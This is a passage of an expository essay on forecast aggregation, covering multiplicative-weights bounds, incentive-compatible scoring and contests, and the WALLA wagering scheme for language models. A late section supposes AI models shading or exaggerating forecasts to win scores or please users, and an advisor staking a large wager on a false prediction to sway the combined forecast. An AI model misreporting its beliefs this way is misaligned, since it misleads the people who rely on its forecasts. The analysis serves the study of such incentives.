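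*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) presents an algorithm that follows the weighted vote of its advisors. Whenever that vote is wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each advisor on the wrong side by a fixed number below 1, such as one half. With one half, each mistake removes at least a quarter of the total weight, because at least half of the total was on the wrong side. The best advisor's weight halves only when that advisor errs. Since the total can't fall below the best advisor's weight, the number of mistakes the algorithm can make is limited. With ten advisors, the best of which makes 20 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 56.

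That is more than twice as many, and no deterministic method can bring the ratio below two in the worst case. If two advisors always disagree, an adversary can make such a method wrong every time, while the better advisor is wrong at most half the time. Littlestone and Warmuth remove the factor of two by having the algorithm choose its answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

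### The proof for probability forecasts

When advisors give probabilities, the natural loss is the *log loss*, the log score with its sign reversed. The algorithm is then the Bayesian update described earlier, which also governs how wealth moves between Kelly bettors. Each of *N* advisors starts with a weight of 1/*N*. In every round, the algorithm outputs the weighted average of their forecasts. Once the outcome is known, it multiplies each advisor's weight by the probability that advisor gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* presents this method and Weighted Majority as special cases of the Aggregating Algorithm, which Vladimir Vovk proposed in 1990. *The Aggregating Algorithm and Laissez-Faire Investment* (Kalnishkan, 2009) explains the method as an investment, which makes the proof short.

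Suppose we split one dollar equally among N advisors, and on each question every advisor divides its money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. Each advisor keeps only the money it placed on the actual outcome. After *T* questions, advisor *i* holds Pᵢ/N, where Pᵢ is the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes.

Let Sₜ be the total money left after question *t*, with S₀ = 1. The weights are the advisors' shares of this total, so the probability that the weighted average gives to the next outcome is exactly Sₜ₊₁/Sₜ. Multiplying these ratios over all *T* questions cancels everything except the last total:

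product of the mixture's probabilities = S_T = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N)/N.

A sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term, so

product of the mixture's probabilities ≥ P_best/N.

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

**mixture's total log loss ≤ best advisor's total log loss + ln N.**

With ten advisors, the excess is at most 2.3 in total, however long the sequence. A forecaster loses that much on a single question by giving a 10% chance to something that then happens. With 1,000 advisors, the limit is only 6.9.

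No algorithm can guarantee a regret below ln *N*, because an adversary can inflict that much in the first round, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and each of ten advisors is certain of a different one. The algorithm must give at least one answer a probability of 10% or less. If that answer is correct, the algorithm loses at least ln 10, or about 2.3, while the advisor who chose it loses nothing.

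### Other ways of scoring

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extend the method to any loss between 0 and 1. They imagine a gambler who lets his friends bet for him. He divides a fixed sum among them for each race according to how well they have done, and hopes to do nearly as well as if he had given it all to "the luckiest of his friends". Their algorithm, Hedge, shrinks a friend's weight according to the size of each loss. In its usual form, it multiplies the weight by e^(−η × loss), where the *learning rate* η controls how strongly one result changes the weights.

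*Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a bound that holds if the loss is also convex, meaning that a blend of forecasts never loses more than the same blend of their losses:

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term accounts for learning too slowly, and the second for overreacting to each result. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the regret at most √((T ln N)/2). For ten advisors and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so a complete failure reduces an advisor's weight by about 13%, and the regret is at most about 34. Someone who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance can instead let η shrink over time, which raises the limit on regret in this example to 48.

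The bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the regret per round still goes to zero. Freund and Schapire also show that regret is much smaller when the best advisor does very well. If someone knows in advance that the best of ten advisors will lose no more than 10 in total, their bound on regret is about 9, whatever the number of rounds.

Log loss avoids the square root because averaging helps more when the loss is strongly curved. Suppose two equally weighted advisors forecast 0.9 and 0.1. If the event happens, their log losses average 1.20, but the log loss of their average forecast, 0.5, is only 0.69. If the loss is instead the distance between forecast and outcome, both figures are 0.5. The Brier score is also curved enough to give a constant limit.

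| Loss | How the algorithm combines forecasts | Largest excess over the best of ten advisors after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Weighted average | 2.3 |
| Brier score | Weighted average | 4.6 |
| Brier score | Vovk's rule | 1.2 |
| Any convex loss from 0 to 1 | Weighted average | 34 |

Vovk's rule replaces the weighted average with a forecast that keeps the loss below a target whichever outcome occurs. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) extends the rule to questions with more than two answers and proves that no method has a better guarantee.

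Vovk and Zhdanov also tested the algorithm on bookmakers, converting betting odds into probabilities. The data covered eight bookmakers on 6,473 English football matches and four bookmakers on 10,087 tennis matches. In both sports, the algorithm's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, although some bookmakers forecast poorly and the leader kept changing. One football bookmaker did clearly worse than the rest, but it also charged unusually high margins. Vovk and Zhdanov suggest that high margins reduce a bookmaker's need for accurate forecasts and make it harder to work out the probabilities behind the odds. The bookmaker's low weight may therefore partly reflect its pricing.

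### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the mixture does nearly as well as the best available advisor on the scored questions. If ten advisors all give heads a 90% chance on a fair coin, the mixture does too. Its average log loss is 1.20 per toss, compared with 0.69 for a forecaster who always says 50%, but its regret is zero because it does as well as the best advisor.

A high weight also doesn't show that an advisor has skill. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on √((T ln N)/2) when there are many advisors and rounds, and their proof uses advisors who answer by tossing coins. If the outcomes are also coin tosses, every method will get half of them right on average, but the luckiest of ten advisors will get about 524 out of 1,000 right on average. With η at 0.136, Hedge would give this advisor about 27 times the weight of one with 500 correct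 answers, even though each still has a one-half chance of being right on the next toss.

The benchmark is also a single advisor, which can be a low standard when advisors have opposite biases. For the earlier pair who always predict 0.3 and 0.7 for a fair coin, the multiplicative update's total loss over 1,000 tosses is about 77 higher than that of their plain average, because the update usually puts nearly all the weight on whichever advisor is ahead. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) instead measures regret against the best fixed weighting of the advisors, because often no single advisor predicts well in every period.

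Kalnishkan describes a method by Thomas Cover and Erik Ordentlich that meets this higher standard. It treats every possible fixed weighting as an advisor and gives them all equal initial weight. For two advisors and 1,000 questions, its log loss exceeds that of the best fixed weighting by at most 6.9. For ten advisors the limit is 62, because there are many more possible weightings.

### When the best advisor changes

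Suppose advisor A gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 on each of the first 500 questions and 0.5 on each of the next 500, while B does the reverse. The plain update adapts slowly, like the Bayesian trader in a changing world, so B's weight takes the whole second half to catch up with A's. The mixture's total log loss is 235 higher than that of someone who switched from A to B at the right time. Its regret is still zero, because neither advisor did better than the mixture over the full 1,000 questions.

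Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, repair this with an algorithm called *fixed share*. After each ordinary update, the algorithm takes a small fraction α of each advisor's weight and divides it equally among the others. No advisor's weight can then fall much below α/(N − 1). Even an advisor that gave zero probability to what happened can recover, whereas under the ordinary update alone its weight would stay at zero.

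The new benchmark is the best sequence of advisors with a given number of switches. If there are *k* switches, the excess log loss is at most

ln N + k ln(N − 1) + k ln(1/α) − (T − k − 1) ln(1 − α).

The terms containing *k* are the excess from finding each new leader, and the last term is the excess from constantly moving weight away from the current one. In the example with A and B, setting α to 0.001 limits the excess to 8.6, compared with 235 for the plain update, and B overtakes A within about a dozen questions of the change.

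If no change occurs, this protection adds little to the limit. With ten advisors and 1,000 questions, the same α raises the limit on the excess over the best single advisor from 2.3 to 3.3. Frequent changes raise it more, to about 45 with five switches and α at 0.005. A larger α also keeps more weight on advisors that deserve little.

α can be set without guessing how often the leader will change. Adamskiy and colleagues show that it can shrink over time in a way that keeps the excess over the best advisor on *any* stretch of questions to at most ln *N* plus the logarithm of the number of the stretch's last question. For ten advisors and a stretch ending at question 1,000, this bound is 9.2. They also prove that, for any algorithm, some version of fixed share has worst-case guarantees at least as good on every stretch. The remedy that Easley and colleagues propose for Bayesian traders, adding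 1/*t*² to every weight, relies on the same idea.

Fixed share responds to a change in which advisor is best only after the new best advisor has started to score better. If the first questions of a new kind are the important ones, their answers will still depend on the old weights.

### When answers come late or never

The algorithms can update an advisor's weight only after an outcome is known, so a forecast about next year's economy cannot affect the weights for a year.

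Short delays do little harm. Vovk and Zhdanov's results looked the same when the algorithm waited for all simultaneous matches to finish before updating. *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs* (2017) studies the general case, in which the algorithm must make several forecasts before it receives any of the outcomes. A crude method still gives a guarantee. If questions arrive in packs of ten, ten separate copies of the algorithm can each handle one position in the pack. Each copy has the outcomes of all its earlier questions before it forecasts again, so its excess is at most ln *N*. For ten advisors, the total excess is at most 23, instead of 2.3 without the delay. Longer waits make the packs larger, which weakens the guarantee.

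If the correct answer to a question is never learned, the weights do not change and the theorem does not cover that question. If people can check only 200 of 1,000 answers, the mixture's loss on those 200 will be close to the best advisor's, but its loss on the other 800 could be anything. Choosing the 200 at random would at least make them a fair sample. If people check only the easy questions, or the ones where an advisor expects a check, they need some other reason to trust the weights on the unchecked questions.

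The theory does better when an advisor is missing. Adamskiy and colleagues describe a version for *specialists*, advisors who answer only some of the questions. When a specialist stays silent, its weight does not change. When it answers, the algorithm multiplies its weight by the probability it gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the mixture gave. A specialist therefore gains weight only by beating the mixture on the same question, and cannot do so by choosing easy questions. This avoids the problem that Gneiting and Raftery raised about comparing scores from different questions. On the questions that a specialist answers, the mixture's log loss exceeds the specialist's by at most ln *N*.

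### When one advisor enters nine times

Suppose somebody enters one AI model nine times under different names, beside one independent rival. The algorithm starts each of the ten entries with a weight of 10%, so the copies hold 90% together. Equal records don't change the weights, so the copies keep that 90% for as long as their record matches the rival's. If the copies forecast 0.9 and the rival forecasts 0.3, the combined forecast is 0.84, even though there are only two opinions and neither has a better record.

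The ln *N* bound still holds, and a better rival would eventually outweigh the copies. But to match their combined weight, it first needs a log-score lead of ln 9, or 2.2. This would take about 27 questions if the rival were as good as advisor A in the first worked example, who knew the true probability of 0.7, and the copies were like B, who always said 0.5.

The repair is to change the starting weights. The proof works for any of them, with advisor *i*'s starting weight πᵢ in place of 1/*N*, and gives

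mixture's total log loss ≤ advisor *i*'s total log loss + ln(1/πᵢ).

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives a more general version, in which the excess is ln(1/πᵢ) divided by the learning rate, where πᵢ is the advisor's starting weight. Giving one advisor more starting weight tightens its guarantee and loosens the others'. Grouping the copies gives the rival half of the weight and splits the other half among the nine copies, so each copy starts with 1/18.

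| | Ten equal weights | Copies grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Copies' combined starting weight | 90% | 50% |
| Combined forecast when copies say 0.9 and rival says 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Largest excess over the rival | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Largest excess over the copied model | ln(10/9) ≈ 0.11 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The last row uses the copies' combined weight because identical advisors act as one advisor in the mixture. Littlestone and Warmuth prove a similar result for their algorithm, where the bound depends on the logarithm of *N*/*k* if *k* of the *N* advisors are equally good. Duplication therefore helps when the duplicated model happens to be the better one. But equal weights would then be right only by accident, because the number of copies of a model is not evidence of its accuracy.

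Exact copies are easy to group, but it is harder to decide whether to group two models from the same developer or models trained on much the same data. Experiments on panels of language models, covered later, measure how often such models err together. The proof holds for any starting weights and gives no method for choosing them, so someone has to judge how similar the advisors are before the track record is very informative.

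### Logical induction

In the algorithms so far, somebody supplies a list of advisors. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, design a market that in effect has every reasonably fast betting strategy on its list. The market assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical statements, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". Ordinary probability theory has trouble with such statements. The definition of π fixes the digit, so the theory requires a perfect reasoner to be certain about it, even if nobody has calculated it.

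In this market, a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the probability the market assigns to the statement. A separate process slowly proves theorems. Each day the market sets prices, and traders buy or sell at them. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking no more than a fixed amount. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

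The algorithm that meets this criterion works through a growing list of all such traders. It gives each one a budget, which limits its losses, and combines their trades into those of a single firm. It then searches for prices that limit the firm's possible gain that day to a tiny amount, however the undecided statements turn out. These daily limits shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so the firm can never make unlimited profits. Because the firm includes a share of every trader's bets and each trader's losses are limited, if any one trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would too, which the prices rule out. The ln(1/πᵢ) bound rests on similar reasoning, because there too the pool does at least as well as a fixed fraction of any one member.

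*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why good forecasts follow. If prices ignored a pattern that a fast program could detect, some trader would exploit the omission, so in the long run the prices must reflect the pattern. For instance, if no fast method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the prices come to reflect this before anyone has run the program on each input.

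The guarantee is much less practical than the ln *N* bound, which applies from the first question. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Traders also cannot collect on statements that are never proved or disproved, so the criterion mainly forces the prices of those statements to be consistent with one another and to stay short of certainty.

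The guarantee also covers only the prices. They become accurate even though most of the strategies on the list are worthless, because the algorithm only has to stop each strategy from profiting without limit. A strategy that profits for a while has exploited a mistake in the prices, but its profits are no evidence of how it would behave in any role other than betting.

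## Theory of incentives: how forecasters report when influence depends on their score

The bounds on reweighting algorithms compare the mixture's performance with that of the advisors' reports. If advisors distort their reports to gain weight, the mixture can do nearly as well as the best reports and still do much worse than the best advisor's actual beliefs would have. How much an advisor gains by distorting its reports depends on the score, on how the scheme turns scores into influence, and on how far ahead the advisor plans.

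Absolute loss, the distance between forecast and outcome, is a simple example of a score that rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.6 probability and reports *r* expects a loss of 0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.4*r*, which equals 0.6 − 0.2*r*. An honest report of 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.48, but the expected loss falls as *r* rises, reaching its minimum of 0.40 at *r* = 1.

The website FiveThirtyEight weighted pollsters partly by past performance, and its public pollster ratings relied mainly on absolute error when Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) studied forecasters' incentives in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*. In one of their examples, one forecaster believes the probability of an event is 0.49 and another believes it is 1. Together these beliefs favour the event, but under absolute loss the two forecasters report 0 and 1, which the algorithm treats as a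 tie.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers consider schemes that multiply each advisor's weight by a factor based on the advisor's report and the outcome. They prove that advisors who want the highest expected weight after the next question will report honestly exactly when that factor is a proper scoring rule. If the questions are independent, the same report also maximises expected weight many questions later, because the factors multiply. Shrinking weights in proportion to the Brier score meets this condition. The Bayesian update rewards exaggeration, because its factor is the probability the advisor gave to what happened, which is not a proper scoring rule. Under that update, honesty is best only for advisors who want the highest expected *logarithm* of weight, as Kelly bettors do with wealth.

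Proper weight updates don't fully solve the problem if the operator still cares about absolute loss. When advisors are honest, a randomised algorithm's absolute loss per question approaches the best advisor's. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild conditions, no scheme of this kind can guarantee this when advisors seek weight. The best guarantee they find is a loss of at most 2.62 times the best advisor's in the long run. The worst cases are contrived, though. In a simulation with ten forecasters and 10,000 questions, truthful updates ended with about 1.02 times the loss of the best forecaster's beliefs. The standard update, which led forecasters to round their reports to 0 or 1, levelled off at between 1.15 and 1.2 times that loss.

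### Prizes for rank

A proper score encourages honesty if forecasters' rewards are proportional to it. Most competitions instead reward whoever scores best. Suppose two forecasters compete on one question, and one reports 0.6. If the other also believes 0.6, reporting it produces a tie, which gives a 50% chance of winning if a coin toss breaks ties. Reporting 0.61 raises that chance to 60%, because the forecaster then wins whenever the event happens, and it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

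The incentive to misreport can be much stronger. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two competing forecasters who believe an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 0.9 would raise the first forecaster's chance of winning to 80%. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled this kind of contest as a game between two forecasters who each value both a good proper score and a bonus for beating the other. They found that the bonus typically makes forecasters report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

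With more competitors, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses. Someone who entered twice, as both Bob and Charlie, would be certain to beat her.

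More questions help Alice. If all three repeat their forecasts on ten such questions, Bob or Charlie beats her outright about 11% of the time, and with 100 questions this almost never happens. But real competitors can choose their exaggerations more carefully. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Besides modelling the games, he modelled what the other entrants were likely to submit and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, neither of which improved his forecasts.

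### Lotteries that reward honesty

No competition can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by counting: such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some false report must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery. With *n* forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, forecaster *i* wins with probability

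1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These probabilities always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so they can only improve their chance of winning by raising their own expected score, and under a proper score the best way to do that is to report honestly. In the two-person contest above, reporting 0.61 instead of 0.60 lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49.995%.

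Designing the contest to reward honesty removes most of its ability to identify the best forecaster. With *n* forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so in a field of 100 a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time, even against 99 people who are always wrong. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1. Honest reporting is strictly best in this version only if forecasters think that the answer to one question carries no information about the others. Identifying the most accurate forecaster also requires some such condition, because if all the questions are really the same question, asking more of them reveals nothing new about who forecasts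 well.

Frongillo and colleagues worked out how many questions such contests need before the winner is likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the best forecaster. They measure each forecaster's error as the average squared gap between the forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. The table applies their formulas with a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success.

| How the contest picks a winner | Are reports honest? | Questions that suffice for 100 forecasters | For 1,000 forecasters |
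|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Brier-based score | No, but the figures assume so | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Most lotteries won | Yes | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative weights | Within 0.01 of beliefs | 166,000 | 212,000 |

The last row uses the weighting algorithm from the previous section as a contest. It picks a winner at random, with each forecaster's chance proportional to the exponential of η times their total score. When η is small, one report barely changes the total over all forecasters, so a forecaster's chance of winning rises almost linearly with their own score. Honest reporting is then nearly optimal, and any report more than 4η from a forecaster's belief does worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

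Frongillo and colleagues conclude that, apart from constant factors, this contest needs no more questions than one in which everybody is honest. However, the constants are large. The proof uses about 100 times as many questions as the first row does, and the Kaggle contest had the equivalent of only 2,278. The theoretical numbers are sufficient to guarantee success, and fewer questions may be enough in practice. But the tolerance is also loose, since a forecaster who is off by 0.3 on every question is within 0.1 of a perfect one.

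### Betting on one's own forecast

Lambert and colleagues (2008) designed a way to reward forecasters continually instead of with one prize. In their *self-financed wagering* scheme, each participant submits a probability and a stake, and the losers' money pays the winners. Participant *i* gains

stakeᵢ × (scoreᵢ − average score of all participants, weighted by stake).

For a fixed stake, this gain rises linearly with the participant's own score, so honest reporting maximizes the expected gain if the score is proper. The gains add up to zero, and nobody can lose more than their stake if scores lie between 0 and 1. The table shows an example with three participants, where the score is 1 minus the Brier score.

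| Player | Report | Stake | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | +2.775 | −4.725 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | +1.275 | −0.225 |
| C | 0.3 | 20 | −4.050 | +4.950 |

If the event happens, for instance, the scores are 0.99, 0.84 and 0.51, and their weighted average is 0.7125. A therefore gains 10 × (0.99 − 0.7125).

A participant can make money in this scheme without knowing anything about the event. Chen, Devanur and colleagues observe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that participants can secure a guaranteed profit when others disagree. If B reports 0.5, the stake-weighted average of the other two forecasts, B gains 0.6 whether or not the event happens. B only needs to know what A and C will report. In a repeated scheme where winnings become weight, an advisor could gain influence by copying the average of its rivals' forecasts.

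The same scheme also yields a weighting algorithm. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, point out that forecasters usually care about their *share* of the weight, because doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. Even the standard update with the Brier score then rewards forecasters for reporting something somewhat different from what they believe. Suppose one of three forecasters believes 0.5 and the other two report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of weight the first forecaster keeps is a larger share of the total. The first forecaster therefore does better by reporting more than 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.3, the best report is about 0.52, so the distortion is small in this case.

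Their repair, the Weighted-Score Update, works as if every forecaster staked a fixed fraction η of their weight in Lambert and colleagues' scheme on each question:

new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)].

The weights still add up to 1, and each forecaster's new weight falls linearly as their own loss rises. Forecasters who care only about their weight on the next question therefore do best by reporting honestly. Those who look further ahead can sometimes gain by shading their forecasts, although the gain was negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues constructed.

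An online version of the lottery contest, ELF-X, makes honesty best for far-sighted forecasters, but Freeman and colleagues could not prove that its regret per question shrinks to zero. Frongillo and colleagues proved that regret per question does shrink to zero under ordinary multiplicative weights when forecasters care about any mixture of their future chances of being chosen, and that such forecasters report approximately honestly. In the table, *regret* is the algorithm's squared-error loss minus that of the best forecaster's beliefs.

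| Algorithm | How far ahead forecasters look | Honesty | Proven limit on regret with 10 forecasters and 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-Score Update | Next question | Exact | 96 |
| Multiplicative weights | Any distance | Within about 0.06 of beliefs | 303 |
| ELF-X | Any distance | Exact | None |

By contrast, the limit for a weighted average of advisors known to be honest was 4.6. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses exact honesty and low regret with far-sighted forecasters, the combination missing from the table.

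Proofs about far-sighted forecasters usually assume that the forecasters treat the questions as independent. This assumption is less restrictive if they learn each answer before forecasting the next question. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that they can then update their beliefs, and the guarantees of Frongillo and colleagues still hold if accuracy is judged against probabilities conditional on earlier outcomes.

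Guaranteeing honesty also increases regret more when the operator sees only one forecast per question, as might happen if consulting every AI model were too expensive. Freeman and colleagues give a truthful algorithm for this case, but with ten forecasters and 1,000 questions its upper bound on regret exceeds 1,000, the largest possible loss. The bound is high partly because of the algorithm itself, not just looser analysis. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that the algorithm's worst-case regret grows like T^(2/3), where T is the number of questions, however one tunes it. The best algorithms without a guarantee of honesty achieve about √*T*.

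Freeman and colleagues tested the Weighted-Score Update on predictions that FiveThirtyEight users had made for all 267 American football games in a season. It performed almost identically to multiplicative weights, though an algorithm tuned for squared error beat both. The users had made their forecasts without facing any of these algorithms, so the test shows how much accuracy is lost by using a truthful update rule, but not whether the rule makes people more honest.

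### Language models that choose their own weight

Stakes in a wagering scheme could serve directly as weights, letting each advisor claim more influence on the questions it knows best. Lambert and colleagues' formula is poorly suited to this because an advisor should stake as much as the rules allow if it expects to beat the others, and nothing otherwise. We could therefore learn little from the stakes about how large an advantage each advisor expects.

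Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, change the formula for use with language models. In their scheme, WALLA, each model submits a prediction and a wager, and the wagers become the weights in the combined forecast. A model's payout is

wager × (own score − baseline − c × wager),

where *c* is a positive constant. The baseline is *leave-one-out*, meaning that it depends only on the other models' predictions and wagers. In one version, WALLA I, it is the others' average score, weighted by their wagers. In the other, WALLA II, it is the score of the others' combined prediction.

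Luo and colleagues prove three properties. First, a model gets its highest expected payout by reporting what it believes, whatever the others do. This holds even if the model would revise its belief after seeing the other reports, a case that Lambert and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover. Second, the best wager equals the model's expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2*c*, or zero if it has no expected advantage. With *c* at one half, a model with an expected advantage of 0.08 should wager 0.08. Third, every prediction, even a bad one, has a best wager, so a developer can train a small network to choose wagers without altering the model that makes the predictions.

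WALLA II removes the free profit that B could make earlier, but WALLA I does not. When B reports 0.5, its score is 0.75 whatever happens. The others' average score is 0.67, so WALLA I still offers B a guaranteed profit on a small enough wager. WALLA II instead compares B's score with the score of the others' combined prediction. That prediction is also 0.5, so B has no advantage. An odd drawback of WALLA II is that a model's expected payout can rise when a rival's prediction improves.

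Because each model has a different baseline, gains and losses no longer cancel, and the operator may have to pay the difference. Suppose *c* is one half, and model A wagers 0.5 and scores 0.9 while model B wagers 0.1 and scores 0.4. Before the charge on wagers, A earns 0.25 and B loses 0.05. The charges bring in 0.13, so the operator pays out 0.07 more than it collects. With scores between 0 and 1, the deficit on one question cannot exceed 1/(4*c*), or 0.5 here, no matter how many models take part. A larger *c* lowers this limit but discourages wagers.

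Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They kept the models fixed and trained only the wager networks, which read each model's internal state after it has processed the question. They compared WALLA with plain averaging and with *stacked generalisation*, which learns the weights centrally from all the models' internal states at once.

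| Test | Plain average | WALLA I | Central weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions, four copies of one model, one of which sees a relevant abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Biomedical questions, four different models, one sees a relevant abstract and another an irrelevant one | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Medical exam questions, four different models | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| General knowledge questions, four different models | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

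WALLA beat the plain average in every row and performed nearly as well as central weighting, without sharing the models' internal states. But on the general knowledge questions, one of the four models scored 87.2% by itself, so combining them did not help.

The gap between WALLA and central weighting was wider in larger groups. In a synthetic forecasting test with known probabilities, Luo and colleagues gave useful evidence to only one of 12 copies. WALLA always gave the informed copy the largest weight, but WALLA's forecast was still about seven times as far from the truth, in relative entropy, as that of central weighting, because the small wagers of the 11 uninformed copies added up.

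These experiments show that models can learn to tell when they have an advantage. They don't test whether the payouts keep models honest, since no model had the chance to change its predictions to get a higher payout. The wagers also reflect each model's *expected* advantage, so an overconfident model may wager too much. It then loses money over time, which gives its developer a reason to correct the overconfidence. Recalibrating one model that had been losing money on the medical exam questions roughly halved its average loss.

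All these guarantees assume that an advisor wants payouts. An advisor that wanted to sway the combined forecast could place a large wager on a false prediction and accept the loss. WALLA makes this expensive, but only when someone eventually learns the answer.

### When these incentives reach an AI model

Scoring can lead an AI model to shade its forecasts only if training, selection or the developer's income depends on the score. A fixed model gives the same answers whether or not a leaderboard exists.

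Scoring affects a model's forecasts most directly through training. Rewarding a model with the Brier score pushes its forecasts towards the probabilities that its information supports, while rewarding it for low absolute error pushes them towards 0 or 1. Rewarding it for beating other models also pushes its forecasts towards extremes, as contests do with human forecasters.

Selection can have this effect without any model pursuing a goal. If Alice, Bob and Charlie were three versions of a model and a developer kept whichever scored best on one question, the developer would always discard the accurate version. This risk is greatest with many versions and few questions. The wrong scoring rule also distorts selection, even with many questions. Under absolute loss, a version that rounds every 0.6 up to 1 will reliably outrank one that reports 0.6, even if both have the same information.

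Developers have reason to act strategically when their income depends on their models' scores. Netflix offered $1 million for the algorithm that best predicted its users' film ratings, and Witkowski and colleagues note that recruiters use Kaggle rankings to find people to hire. A developer with that much at stake can tune a model to win, as Landgraf did.

A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts can't remove other incentives to misreport. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite evidence that weather forecasters who serve the public overstate small chances of rain, for example by reporting 25% when they believe 5%, because people dislike being surprised by rain. A model trained to please its users could learn to distort its forecasts in a similar way under any weighting scheme. An advisor whose forecasts can change the outcome has a further reason to distort them.

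## Forecasting tournaments: how much of a record is skill

Even if every forecaster reports honestly, the one with the best score may not be the best forecaster. A score mixes skill with luck, and only the skill carries over to the next set of questions. Forecasters who did unusually well therefore tend to fall back towards the average, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. If skill and luck are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

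expected future lead over the average = past lead × (variance of skill / variance of scores).

Suppose the true skill of a group of bots has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the luck in their scores also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of the scores is then 4 + 4 = 8, half of which comes from skill, so a bot that finishes 6 points above the average will, on average, finish only 3 points above it next time. With four times as many questions, the standard deviation of luck would fall to 1 point, and the bot would keep 80% of its lead on average. Organisers can't observe skill directly, but they can estimate its share of the variance, because that share equals the correlation between the same forecasters' scores on two separate, similar sets of questions.

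The size of the field matters too, because a large tournament will produce an impressive top score even if no bot in it has any special ability. If ten bots have exactly the same skill and luck typically moves their scores by 2 points, the winner will finish about 3 points above its true level. With 100 equal bots the excess is about 5 points, and with 1,000 it is about 6.5.

### Why the best forecaster may never win

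Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found a stranger problem. He simulated tournaments of 100 yes-or-no questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant had a fixed error σ. When the true probability was *p*, the contestant answered *p* + σ or *p* − σ at random. He ranked contestants by their total Brier score, which had an expected value of

Σ p(1 − p) + 100σ².

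The first term comes from the randomness of the events and is the same for every contestant. In this tournament it was 16.75. Only the second term depends on skill, and it is small. A contestant who is off by 0.1 on every question will finish, on average, one point behind a perfect forecaster.

When two contestants met head to head, the more accurate one usually won. A contestant with an error of 0.10 beat one with an error of 0.15 in 78% of tournaments, and one with an error of 0.20 in 92%. Aldous then entered 300 contestants at once, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

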